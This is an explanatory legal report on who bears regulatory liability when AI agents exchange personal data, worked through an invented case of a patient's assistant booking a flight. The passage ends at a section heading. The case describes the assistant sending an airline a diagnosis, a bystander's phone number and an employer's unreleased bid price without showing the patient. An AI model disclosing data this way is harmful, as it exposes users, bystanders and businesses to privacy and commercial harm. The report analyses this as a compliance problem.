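# Regulatory liability when AI agents disclose personal data to other agents

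## What it means for one agent to disclose personal data to another

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions, including sending messages, towards a goal a person has set. People use agents to book travel, keep a diary and shop, and companies use them to deal with customers. A person's agent can therefore make arrangements with a company's agent through messages that no human reads. These messages usually contain personal data such as a name and some dates, and sometimes much more. If they disclose too much, someone may have to answer to a regulator or compensate the person concerned. Who is responsible depends on whether data protection, health privacy or trade secrets law applies.

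The practice is recent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that agents have entered the mainstream and that people now use them widely for everyday personal tasks. When the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026, William Malcolm, an executive director there, named booking flights among the things personal agents could be doing.

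### How an agent comes to hold a person's data

A language model on its own only produces text. The ICO's *Introduction* to its report explains that developers create an agent by connecting such a model to other tools, including databases, memory, operating systems and ways of acting on the outside world. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from Spain's data protection authority, explains that the agent breaks a task into subtasks and calls on a tool or service for each one. In the AEPD's example of a business trip, the agent finds the trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks exchange rates and transport routes, looks up the weather, buys the tickets and forwards the paperwork. Several of these steps send information outside the organisation.

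According to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a general-purpose personal assistant might need access to the user's communications, calendars, accounts and possibly even identity documents, and it may also take in information about third parties the user deals with. Many tasks also require the user's login details. Some agents control the cursor and view the screen, which, as the AEPD points out, gives them the same data and powers as the user.

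Memory adds to the personal data an agent holds. The model retains nothing from one session to the next, so developers attach memory as a separate component. Short-term memory covers the current task. Long-term memory can hold records of earlier actions and a continuously updated profile of the user, drawn from past conversations. How developers organise this memory matters a great deal for disclosure. The AEPD contrasts two extremes, a memory divided by task, case and user, and a single repository that holds everything and leaves the agent to select what to use each time. With the second design, an agent booking a flight can access a fact the user supplied for a medical appointment.

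Some of this data has to be disclosed, since no airline will issue a ticket without a passenger's name. The rest is disclosed without being needed. An airline's web form has no field for a diagnosis, but an agent can write to another agent in ordinary language and include whatever seems relevant. The AEPD warns that an agent with too much freedom in calling tools may communicate information unnecessarily if nobody has prepared it to tell the relevant from the irrelevant. How often this happens needs to be tested. The AEPD also observes that calls to outside services are partial outputs not addressed to the user, so neither the user nor the organisation in charge may notice them. Gardhouse and colleagues see the underlying difficulty in agents that work across personal and professional settings, because information that is appropriate in one setting may be inappropriate in the other.

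### A message between agents is a legal event

In this report, the user is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The provider is the company that builds the agent or offers it as a service. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own business. The disclosing agent sends the data to the receiving agent. The data subject is the person the data is about, who may be the user or someone else. A bystander is a data subject who is not the user and has no dealings with the agent, such as a friend named in an email.

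Two more terms come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, alone or jointly with others. A processor is whoever processes personal data on behalf of a controller and under its instructions.

The regulation defines "processing" very broadly. Article 4(2), reproduced in *CHAPTER I* on the website of Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, covers any operation performed on personal data, "whether or not by automated means", including retrieval, use and "disclosure by transmission". A single booking message therefore involves several acts of processing. The disclosing agent retrieves data from an inbox, combines it with other data and transmits it, and the receiving agent collects and stores it. The definition does not require a human to have written, approved or read the message.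 US health privacy law is just as broad on this point. *§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines disclosure as any release, transfer or provision of access "outside the entity holding the information".

If an agent's message is a legal event, someone other than the agent has to answer for it. The GDPR defines controllers, processors and recipients as natural or legal persons, public authorities, agencies or other bodies. The ICO says that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", even where an organisation would like to blame one for an error, which weighs against counting software as an "other body". The ICO describes its report as early thinking and not formal guidance, so the statement is not binding, but it is consistent with how the law already treats people who act for an organisation. The European Commission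 explains that employees who process personal data do so to fulfil the organisation's tasks as controller. It would be odd if a company were responsible for an email sent by a clerk but not for the same email sent by its software.

The AEPD treats agents as a means of processing, and recommends first analysing the work as if people had done it. An office assistant, an outside travel agency and an agent could all arrange an employee's trip with the same data, and the questions about purpose, necessity and legal basis would be the same for each. The reviewer should then add whatever is specific to agents, such as extra recipients or long-term memory.

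One objection is that an employer can instruct a clerk and predict roughly what the clerk will do, while an agent may act in ways nobody foresaw. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control an agent's behaviour, but says they still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. This seems right, but it establishes only that some person or organisation is responsible, and an agent's supply chain may contain several candidates. The ICO lists the division of controller and processor responsibilities along that chain among the new risks agents bring.

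### Three bodies of law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers any information relating to a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It binds controllers and processors with an establishment in the EU, and those elsewhere who offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The UK has its own version, which the ICO enforces. The GDPR does not cover data about companies as such (recital 14). It also does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity, but it does apply to controllers and processors who provide the means for that activity (recital 18). Someone who books a holiday through an assistant may therefore have no duties under the GDPR, while the company behind the assistant has many. The AEPD's guidelines leave out domestic use of agents, which is unfortunate because that is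 where personal assistants mostly operate.

HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is narrower. Its privacy rules protect identifiable health information only when "covered entities" or their "business associates" hold it. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and healthcare providers that carry out standard transactions such as insurance claims electronically. Business associates are firms that handle the information on a covered entity's behalf. An airline selling tickets is neither. The US health department (HHS) applied these rules to software in a 2019 answer, *Does a HIPAA covered entity that fulfills an individual’s request to transmit*. If a patient has a clinic send health data to an app the patient chose, and the app is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, HIPAA no longer protects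 the data once the app receives it. If the clinic supplied the app, or someone built it for the clinic, the clinic could be liable for what the app discloses. The answer predates today's agents, but the same test fits an AI assistant, which is also software that receives health data.

Trade secret law protects whoever lawfully holds valuable confidential information, typically a business, rather than individuals' privacy. The U.S. Code (2021) requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that it has independent economic value because others do not know it. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (chapter *Subject matter and scope*) similarly requires that the information is secret, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Trade secret law binds people generally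 rather than particular sectors or roles. Under the directive, an infringer can be "any natural or legal person", so the agent itself again cannot be one.

### The patient, the airline and the clinic

One invented case combines the three. A patient is about to have knee surgery and wants to fly to her sister's afterwards to recover, but she has to be back in time for a meeting with one of her employer's clients. She asks her personal assistant, an agent she subscribes to as a private customer, to book the flight and a wheelchair at the airport. She has connected her email, calendar and files to it, and her work calendar feeds into the same account.

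The assistant asks the clinic's agent when the patient may fly. She has authorised the clinic to share her records with the assistant, and the clinic's agent replies with a date but also gives the diagnosis, the date of the operation and the surgeon's name. The assistant then sends the airline's agent twelve items, of which the booking needs five.

| Item sent to the airline's agent | Where the assistant got it | Whom it concerns | Needed? |
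|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Account profile | Patient | Yes |
| Date of birth | Account profile | Patient | Yes |
| Travel dates | Her request, her calendar and the clinic's reply | Patient | Yes |
| Payment token | Stored payment method | Patient | Yes |
| Wheelchair request | Her request | Patient | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Clinic's agent | Patient | No |
| Surgery date | Clinic's agent | Patient | No |
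| Surgeon's name | Clinic's agent | Surgeon and patient | No |
| Insurance number | Scanned card in her files | Patient | No |
| Sister's phone number | An email | Sister | No |
| Name of the employer's client | Work calendar | Client and employer | No |
| Employer's unreleased bid price | Document attached to the calendar entry | Employer | No |

The payment token is a code that stands in for the card number. No attacker was involved, the patient got her flight, and nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. But the sister is a bystander who never agreed to anything, and the employer has lost control of a price it had not yet released. Some of the needed items are not harmless either. A wheelchair request reveals something about a person's health, and Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data broadly enough that the request may fall within it.

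In the Madrid version, the clinic and the airline are Spanish companies, and the assistant's provider is a foreign company that offers its service in Spain. The GDPR can apply to all three organisations, and to the diagnosis both when it passes from the clinic to the assistant and when it passes from the assistant to the airline. The patient may fall under the household exemption, but this is less certain because the message includes her employer's business, and recital 18 limits the exemption to activity with no professional or commercial connection. For the bid price, the employer would rely on Spanish trade secret law, because the directive harmonises national laws, according to EUR-Lex's summary, *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*.

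In the Boston version, the patient flies within the United States and every organisation is American, with no establishment or customers in the EU, so the GDPR does not apply. The clinic is a covered entity under HIPAA because it bills insurers electronically, so HIPAA governs what its agent sends. That protection ends when the diagnosis reaches the assistant, because the patient chose the assistant herself and the clinic had no part in providing it. Consumer privacy law governs the assistant's message to the airline, which is the one that went wrong. If the clinic had supplied the assistant, HIPAA could govern that message too. The employer's claim over the bid price would rest on US trade secret law.

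### The order of questions

A reviewer of either version, whether a regulator, a company's data protection officer or a lawyer for the sister, does best to establish first who the controller was, then what the processing was for, and then whether the airline needed the diagnosis. Each answer depends on the one before it.

1. What exactly did each agent send, to whom, and which of the items are personal data?
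2. Who was the controller for each transmission and for each receipt, and did anyone act as a processor or a joint controller?
3. What legal basis did each controller have, and could the assistant give any consent on the patient's behalf?
4. Which items did the purpose require?
5. If the case is American, did the health information come from a body that HIPAA regulates, and did HIPAA still apply when the information moved on?
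6. Do the client's name and the bid price qualify as trade secrets, and who acquired or disclosed them unlawfully?
7. What did the communication standard the agents used record about permission and purpose?
8. Under test, does the assistant overshare regularly, or was this message a rare failure?
9. Who must notify the regulator and the people affected, and who pays?

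## Tracing what was sent, to whom, and whether it is personal data

The assistant's message to the airline was one of several movements of the patient's data. A reviewer needs a list of them all, called a flow record, before assigning roles or judging what was necessary. The record has one line for each hop, meaning each time data passes from one organisation or system to another. Each line gives the sender, recipient, data items, route, countries involved and how long the recipient keeps the data.

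*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes something similar called "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from source data to final effect with one entry per handoff between agents. The chain also covers what a system inferred and decided. Someone reviewing a disclosure can start with less, because they first need to know what data was sent and to whom.

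Agents can pass on data in a message, in a tool call (a query to an outside service such as a calendar), through shared memory or in a log. Shared memory and logs are easy to miss. If two companies' agents read the same store, one company can disclose data to the other just by writing to it, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes "otherwise making available". Engineers keep logs for debugging and may not think of them as a disclosure.

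The reviewer does best to start with the exact text in the disclosing agent's log and compare it with the receiving agent's copy. The reviewer then traces each item back to where the agent read it, and forward to every system that received it. Contracts should supply the countries and retention periods. Running the task again can't replace a log, because the AEPD lists non-repeatable behaviour among the vulnerabilities of agents, and a second run may well produce a different message. A log's weight as evidence depends on the message format and on whether anyone signed the record.

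The table below works through the Madrid version. It assumes that the assistant's provider is an American company, and that the provider and the airline each pay another American company, a model host, to run their agent's language model. The retention periods are invented.

| From | To | Data items | Route | Countries | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's email, calendar and files | Assistant's provider | Insurance number, sister's phone number, client's name, bid price, calendar dates | Tool calls | Spain to US | Until the patient deletes it |
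| Assistant's provider | Its model host | All twelve items, plus other emails the assistant read while searching | Model request | Within US | 30 days |
| Assistant's provider | Clinic | Name, date of birth, question about flying | Message | US to Spain | Life of the patient file |
| Clinic | Assistant's provider | Earliest flying date, diagnosis, surgery date, surgeon's name | Message | Spain to US | Until the patient deletes it |
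| Assistant's provider | Its own log | Full text of both exchanges | Log | Within US | 90 days |
| Assistant's provider | Airline | All twelve items | Message | US to Spain | Three years |
| Airline | Its model host | All twelve items | Model request | Spain to US | 30 days |
| Airline | Its own log | All twelve items | Log | Within Spain | One year |
| Airline | Payment company | Payment token, ticket price | Tool call | Within Spain | Five years |

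Four companies now hold the diagnosis in six places outside the clinic. If the airline deletes it from the booking record, a copy stays in the log. The provider's model host also received emails that the assistant read but never passed on. A reviewer who looked only at the message to the airline would miss this.

The record should list the kinds of data and point to the log. If it repeats the diagnosis, it becomes a seventh copy. Logs are copies too. The AEPD's suggested measures include selective no-log policies and strict retention periods, which reduce the number of copies but also the evidence. If the patient complains after four months, the provider's log will be gone and only the airline's will remain.

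### The duties behind the record

Article 30 of the GDPR obliges controllers to keep a register of their processing that covers the purposes, the categories of people, data and recipients, any transfers outside the EU and, where possible, the time limits for deletion. Processors keep a shorter version. The register describes processing in general, so the provider's entry for travel bookings could be accurate without recording anything about this message. A flow record lets the reviewer check the register against what happened. The airline's register, for example, probably mentions wheelchair requests but not diagnoses.

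Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to tell people who will receive their data, or at least which categories of recipient will. Model hosts count as recipients because the definition includes companies that process data on the controller's behalf. When the controller collects data from the person concerned, Article 13 requires it to provide this information at that time. When the data comes from elsewhere, Article 14 allows a reasonable period of up to one month, but a controller that intends to pass the data on must inform the person no later than the first disclosure.

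If the provider is a controller for the sister's phone number and expects its assistant to share such details, it should have told her by the time the number went to the airline. Article 14 excuses a controller where informing someone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a provider would surely rely on that exception if an inbox had hundreds of correspondents. The argument is weaker for one person whose number the assistant had singled out and was about to send.

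The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when an organisation uses people's information without their knowledge. It expects this to be harder to detect when agents exchange messages that no human can observe. It says controllers' obligations still remain the same, and that organisations must consider how to meet them before processing begins.

People can also ask a controller who received their data. Article 15 gives everyone a right of access to their own data, including information about "the recipients or categories of recipient". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on this wording after a citizen asked Österreichische Post, Austria's main postal operator, who had received his data. People have a right to the recipients' actual identities, even though the wording seems to let the controller choose which to give, according to the court's press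 release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-154/21* (2023). The controller may give categories instead only if it cannot identify the recipients, or if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. According to the law firm Wiggin, the court reasoned that access enables people to use their other rights, such as correction, erasure and bringing proceedings. For example, the sister cannot ask an airline to erase her number if she does not know which airline has it.

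### Recipients chosen at run time

Advance notice works best when an organisation knows its recipients, as when a clinic can name its laboratory and billing firm. But the patient connected her email to the assistant long before she thought of this trip, and the provider could not have known then which airline its agent would contact. The agent might also ask four airlines for a quote and book with one. The other three would then hold her data even though she bought nothing from them.

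Naming a category of recipient partly solves this, and Articles 13 and 14 permit it. "Airlines and travel companies that you ask the assistant to contact" would give the patient a fair idea of what to expect, whereas "third-party agents and partners" could describe almost anyone. But even the more specific wording does not prepare her for an airline receiving her diagnosis, and it does not help the sister, who never saw the notice.

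Listing a category of recipients in the notice also does not settle a later access request. Wiggin says the exception covers recipients whom it is "not (yet)" possible to identify, which describes the provider's position before the booking. Once the message has been sent, there is an actual recipient, and the provider ought to know who it is. Baker McKenzie's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-154/21* (2023), another law firm's note on the case, suggests keeping up-to-date records of data sharing as one way to be able to answer. A provider that kept no such record could plead impossibility, but it would be relying on its own failure, and the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. The record also has to identify a company, so an agent's display name or network address is not enough if nobody can connect it to a legal entity.

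Two design choices would reduce the problem, though neither informs bystanders. The AEPD's measures include service catalogues and whitelists. If an assistant can deal only with approved airlines, its provider can name the recipients in advance, but the assistant is less useful than one that can deal with anyone. Alternatively, the assistant could show the patient the airline's name and the items just before sending them, which would have given her a chance to notice the diagnosis.

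### Transfers outside the EU

The country column matters because Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Chapter V allows a transfer if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately, if safeguards such as standard contractual clauses are in place, or if one of a few exceptions for specific situations applies.

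In the Madrid version, the clinic's reply to the assistant and the airline's request to its model host both go from Spain to the United States, so each needs a basis under Chapter V of the GDPR. The assistant's message to the airline, the worst disclosure in the case, raises no transfer problem because it goes from the United States to Spain. The restriction does not bind the patient when she gives her own data to an American app as a private individual, because Article 44 places its conditions on controllers and processors. The provider's requests to its model host never leave the United States, but they may still count as transfers to a third country, because the GDPR binds the provider for its customers in Spain and the requests send those customers' data to another American company.

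Choosing recipients at run time also makes it harder to comply with the rules on international transfers. Companies must agree standard contractual clauses before the data moves, and a company whose agent has just discovered a foreign airline will not have done so. One exception allows transfers necessary to perform a contract with the data subject, or to take steps she requested before entering into it. This could cover the five items that a foreign airline needs for her booking, but it would not cover the diagnosis, which the airline did not need.

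### Which of the twelve items are personal data

Most items on the list are easy to classify. The name, date of birth, travel dates, payment token, wheelchair request, diagnosis, surgery date and insurance number are personal data because they relate to the patient, whom the message identifies. The surgeon's name is the surgeon's personal data even though it concerns their work. The sister's phone number is her personal data even without her name, because a number that reaches one person can identify her. The client's name is personal data only if the client is an individual rather than a company. The bid price is not personal data because it concerns only the employer's business.

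It is harder to tell whether the recipient holds personal data when the sender replaces identifying details with a code and keeps the key. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. The sender can still identify the person, but the recipient may not be able to.

The leading authority is the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with random 33-digit codes and passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key. Some shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. A lower court annulled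 the decision because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case arose under Regulation 2018/1725, which applies to EU institutions, but one of its recitals calls for courts to interpret provisions it shares with the GDPR in the same way.

The CJEU rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data is always personal data for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, the recipient, if it could neither undo the pseudonymisation while the data was under its control nor identify people by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The court does not count a means of identification if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

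The EDPS objected that this would let data lose the law's protection. The court answered that the analysis starts again when the recipient passes the data on. If the next recipient may reasonably be able to identify the person, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever the next recipient does with it.

The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. That duty belongs to the relationship between the controller and the data subject, so the CJEU assessed it at the time of collection and from the controller's perspective. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court explained that the duty exists partly to let people decide whether to hand over their data. This creates a difficulty for providers whose agents choose recipients months after collection, and it is a good reason to make the categories of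 recipients in a notice as specific as possible. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the CJEU's press release, notes that the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Deloitte could in fact have identified anyone. This ruling and the Austrian one both postdate Brexit, so UK courts may take them into account but are not bound by them.

### The payment token

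Suppose only the payment company can convert the payment token back into a card number. Tokenisation then protects the card number from theft, but the airline still knows whose token it is, because it received the token in the same message as the patient's name and date of birth. The token is therefore personal data in the airline's hands.

The answer could change further along the chain. Suppose the airline gives a fraud-detection contractor a file containing only tokens and ticket prices. If each token works for only one purchase, the contractor may have no realistic way of identifying anyone, and the file may not be personal data for it. If the patient's token stays the same across purchases, the contractor can assemble her purchase history, which might be enough to identify her when combined with other records. If the contractor sends the tokens to the payment company, which can look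 up the card, they are personal data for that transfer. In all these cases the airline can link the tokens to its passengers, so its notice must cover the contractor, at least by category.

The same test applies to a provider that replaces the patient's name with a code before calling its model host. The request would still contain a surgeon, an operation date and a sister's phone number, all details that could be checked against other records. Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution* warns against reading the judgment in a way that disregards established de-identification techniques, and deleting a name from free text is much weaker than those techniques. The test also takes account of available technology. Agents that can search and compare records make it easier to identify someone, so data that was anonymous for a recipient a few years ago may not be now.

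### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this relative approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under a draft recital that appears in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a document of member states' comments, information would not be personal data "for a given entity" that lacks means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. Much of the recital follows the CJEU, but this test considers only the entity's own means, whereas the court also looked at what later recipients could do.

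The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, objected to the proposal early on. The IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports their argument that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". Within weeks, a leaked draft showed that the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the new definition. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reports that several delegations considered the definition a substantial change to the regulation.

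The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament must still settle its own position before the institutions can begin negotiations. In July, Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading Parliament's work, said the reform should leave the definition alone, according to Tar (2026), in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The federation is itself lobbying for amendments.

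The Commission's definition is not law, and it has lost the support of the Council and at least one of Parliament's lead negotiators. For now, a company that receives a bare payment token must apply the existing definition as the CJEU interpreted it in 2025, and should record why it believes it cannot identify the cardholder.

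## Deciding who is controller, joint controller or processor

The flow record shows which organisations handled the patient's data, but not which of them must justify doing so. A controller must have a legal basis, inform people and answer their requests. A processor has fewer duties. It must follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure and tell the controller about breaches. If the company behind the assistant is only a processor, nobody may have owed the sister an explanation for the use of her phone number.

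EU regulators assign these roles with the help of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). The guidelines do not bind courts, but they draw heavily on the CJEU's case law. The EDPB considers that roles depend on what each organisation actually does, so a company that decides why and how to process data is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor.

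### The EDPB's test

The test starts with the purpose of the processing, and the EDPB suggests asking why it is taking place and who decided that it should. Only a controller can make that decision. Earning a fee does not by itself give a company its own purpose, so a firm paid to run another company's payroll can still be a processor.

A controller must also decide the essential means of processing: which data to process, whose data, for how long, and which categories of recipient may have it. A processor may decide practical matters such as which software to use and the details of security. In the EDPB's payroll example, the employer decides whom to pay, how much, how long to keep the data and what to tell the tax office, while the payroll firm chooses the software.

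An agent tends to make the choices that belong to the controller under this test. When the assistant wrote to the airline, it chose the recipient and decided to include the diagnosis and the sister's number. No person made those choices at the time, and software cannot be a controller. The reviewer therefore has to find out who made them beforehand, through instructions or default settings, or who left them to the agent.

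The last step is to identify which operation is being assessed. The same company can be a controller for one operation and a processor for another, so roles need to be assessed separately for reading the inbox, sending the message and storing it at the airline. But the EDPB also warns against dividing processing too finely, because steps that look unconnected may together form one set of operations with a joint purpose.

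A company can be a controller even if it never looks at the data. The EDPB gives the example of a business that commissions market research, tells the researchers what to ask and receives only statistics. It is still the controller for the interviews. A company also remains a controller if it wrongly believed it was processing no personal data.

Two organisations are joint controllers if both take part in deciding the purposes and means of the processing. They may decide together, or their decisions may converge, meaning that the decisions complement each other and the processing could not happen without both. Passing data from one organisation to another is not enough. In an EDPB example very close to the patient's case, a travel agency sends its customers' data to an airline and a hotel chain, and all three are separate controllers. If they set up a common booking platform and agreed what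 it stores and who has access, they would become joint controllers, but only for that platform. An airline and an assistant's provider that merely use the same agent protocol have not made such joint decisions.

### The AEPD's catalogue of services

The AEPD applies the EDPB's test to agents that organisations deploy, starting from how the work would be done without an agent. An agent that runs entirely on the organisation's own machines involves no new parties. Most agents use outside services, and the role of each service depends on what data it receives and why.

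| What the outside service does | Its usual role |
|---|---|
| Supplies facts such as opening hours or share prices, and cannot link the query to a user | None |
| Translates, stores or analyses non-personal material, but links it to a user, for example to save the context | Processor |
| Handles personal data that the agent sends it as part of the task | Processor |
| Supplies personal data from its own records, such as a public register | Separate controller |
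| Receives personal data for its own activity, such as an insurer that a clinic's agent contacts about the cost of treatment | Separate controller |
| Provides the whole agent to the organisation as a service | Processor |

The clinic's reply to the patient's assistant is similar to the message to the insurer. The clinic answers as part of caring for its patient, and the assistant's provider does not work for the clinic. A software company that runs the clinic's agent is the clinic's processor.

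The processor entries apply only while the service uses the data solely for the task it was given. A model host that answers requests and then deletes them is a processor, but one that retrains its models on them is using the data for its own purpose. The AEPD accepts that such reuse may be lawful and expects the organisation to check the terms of service for it. In the UK, the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* similarly advises companies in an AI supply chain to work out how much control they have over the processing and document the result.

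The AEPD compares the provider of a complete agent to a travel agency that an organisation hires for an employee's trip, and calls both processors. The EDPB, however, treats an agency that arranges travel for individual customers as a controller. The two positions are compatible if the agency's role depends on who the customer is. An employer can instruct the agency on how to handle its staff's data and can answer for the result, whereas a holidaymaker gives no such instructions and leaves the agency to work out what the airline needs.

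### The household exemption

The AEPD's catalogue does not cover private users, so general principles apply to the patient's assistant. The household exemption in Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR covers activities such as correspondence and the holding of addresses (recital 18), and booking a private flight seems to fit. If the patient had phoned the airline, mentioned her knee and left her sister's number, few people would expect her to have a legal basis for sharing that information.

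Two CJEU judgments on the GDPR's predecessor limit the household exemption. In Lindqvist (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden published web pages about her colleagues. The court held that the exemption does not cover publishing data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can read it. In Ryneš (2014), a Czech homeowner installed a camera after someone broke his windows, and it also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. The court held that this was not a "purely" personal activity, but accepted that the exemption covers letters and address books even when they touch on other people's private lives.

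The patient is probably exempt. Her message to one airline is closer to a letter than to a web page. An assistant with a permanent connection to her inbox takes in data about everyone who writes to her, but those people chose to write, so comparing it to a camera that films the street is not very convincing. The client's name and bid price in the message are a stronger objection, but the trip was private and the work data got into the message by accident. She would not be exempt if she had asked the assistant to arrange the client meeting.

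Even then, the exemption would apply only to the patient. The company that provides the means for her household activity is still subject to the GDPR, but recital 18 does not specify whether it is a controller or a processor.

If the provider is a processor, it acts for someone who has no duties under the GDPR. The EDPB explains that a processor's work derives its lawfulness from the controller's activity, but here that person's activity would not be regulated. The provider would have to keep the sister's number secure, but nobody would need a legal basis for using it. The EDPB wants the concept of controller read broadly to avoid gaps like this.

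The gap makes sense in some cases, though. The EDPB does not treat an email service that only transmits messages as the controller of their contents; the controller is normally the sender. If the sender is a private person writing to a friend, the GDPR does not regulate what they write about other people. The assistant's provider could argue that it too only carries out its user's wishes. But the assistant did more than transmit what its user wrote. It searched the inbox, picked out twelve items and wrote the message itself, and the patient saw none of it.

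### The provider as controller

The case for treating the provider as controller rests on how much it decides. It chooses whether the assistant remembers things between tasks, searches the whole inbox or only messages about the trip, asks before sending, and may write to anyone at all. These choices largely determine the essential means. The patient decided to connect her accounts and asked for a flight. Beyond that, she can perhaps change a setting or delete a conversation.

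The ICO thinks members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to apply and update governance rules for an agent without help, and it stresses suppliers' responsibility to provide systems that suit their customers.

The provider could be a controller even if the purpose, a trip to her sister's, was entirely the patient's. The EDPB regards a travel agency as a controller even though its customers choose their own trips. It reaches the same result for a taxi service that takes bookings from companies. Each journey starts with a customer's request, but the taxi service designed its booking platform for its own business and decides which data to collect and how long to keep it.

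A provider's reuse of personal data is the clearest evidence that it has purposes of its own. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads GDPR supervision of a number of global technology companies, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* on 4 December 2026. Several of the companies had planned to train AI models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The DPC considers this unlawful and obtained commitments that it will not happen. It also drew attention to people who write to someone without knowing that the person has an agent.

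The statement concerns training and does not identify the controller of a booking message. A company that trained its models on inboxes would plainly be the controller for that training, but it could still argue that it only acts on instructions when it books a flight.

A provider that does not reuse the data has a stronger argument that it is a processor. The EDPB considers a company that stores its customers' records with a large cloud service to be the controller, even though the company could not negotiate the service's standard terms. Fixed terms and defaults therefore do not make a provider a controller by themselves. However, the company in that example knows what it is storing and why. The EDPB also expects a processor to describe its service in detail so that the customer can actively approve how the processing works, and few people who install an assistant do this.

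### User and provider as joint controllers

The patient and the provider could also be joint controllers. In Wirtschaftsakademie (2018), a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company statistics. According to the EDPB's account of the judgment, the company was a joint controller because it set parameters for its target audience and for promoting its activities, even though it did not need access to the visitors' data. In Fashion ID (2019), an online clothes shop embedded Facebook's "Like" button, which sent data about the shop's visitors to Facebook. The shop was jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

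The patient acted rather like the shop. She connected another company's tool to an inbox full of other people's data, and the tool transmitted some of it. The message would not have been sent without her request, and the provider's design affected both whether it was sent and what it contained. On this view, the two jointly control the search of the inbox and the message to the airline, while the provider alone controls its memory store and any training.

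Both judgments involved organisations promoting themselves, so they are a poor fit for a woman booking a flight. If the household exemption covers her, joint control has no practical consequences for her. It matters for users outside the exemption, such as a freelance consultant who runs client work through a consumer assistant. The consultant would have duties, though not necessarily equal to those of the other parties, because the CJEU considers how far and at what stage each party was involved.

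Joint control does not help the provider either, since it remains a controller whether or not its user is also one. Being unable to read its users' messages would not help it either. In a case about door-to-door preaching, the CJEU held the Jehovah's Witnesses community jointly responsible for the notes its members took. The EDPB points out that the community did not need to have access to the notes or to have given its members written instructions. It was enough that it organised and coordinated the preaching and knew in general terms that members processed data for it. The main dispute for the provider is therefore whether it is a controller or a processor.

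### Facts that tip the balance

A reviewer should begin with the provider's terms of service and privacy notice. If these let the provider use inbox data for training, advertising or product improvement, that is strong evidence that the provider is a controller. Commissions from the companies the assistant contacts are also strong evidence, because they give the provider its own interest in who receives the data. The EDPB does not count payment for a service as a purpose, but a commission that influences the choice of recipient is more than payment for a service.

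It also matters who selected the content. If the assistant shows the patient the airline's name and the twelve items and she presses "send", the decision looks much more like hers. An approval screen with only the words "Contact the airline?" is not enough, because she cannot decide to share a diagnosis she does not know is included. The provider also has little to control if the assistant runs on her own phone and keeps nothing from a task once it ends.

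In the patient's case, the assistant chose the items and sent them without showing her. The provider keeps the clinic's reply until she deletes it, which gives her some say, but the provider alone decided to log the full exchange for 90 days. On these facts the provider is probably a controller, even if it never trains on her data. If her employer had supplied the same software for business trips, under a contract with proper instructions, the employer would be the controller and the provider its processor.

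None of the judgments discussed here applies these factors to a consumer assistant, and regulators are wary of general answers. The EDPB's consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concern a different use of AI, but they also leave the roles to be decided case by case.

### How far Russmedia extends the role

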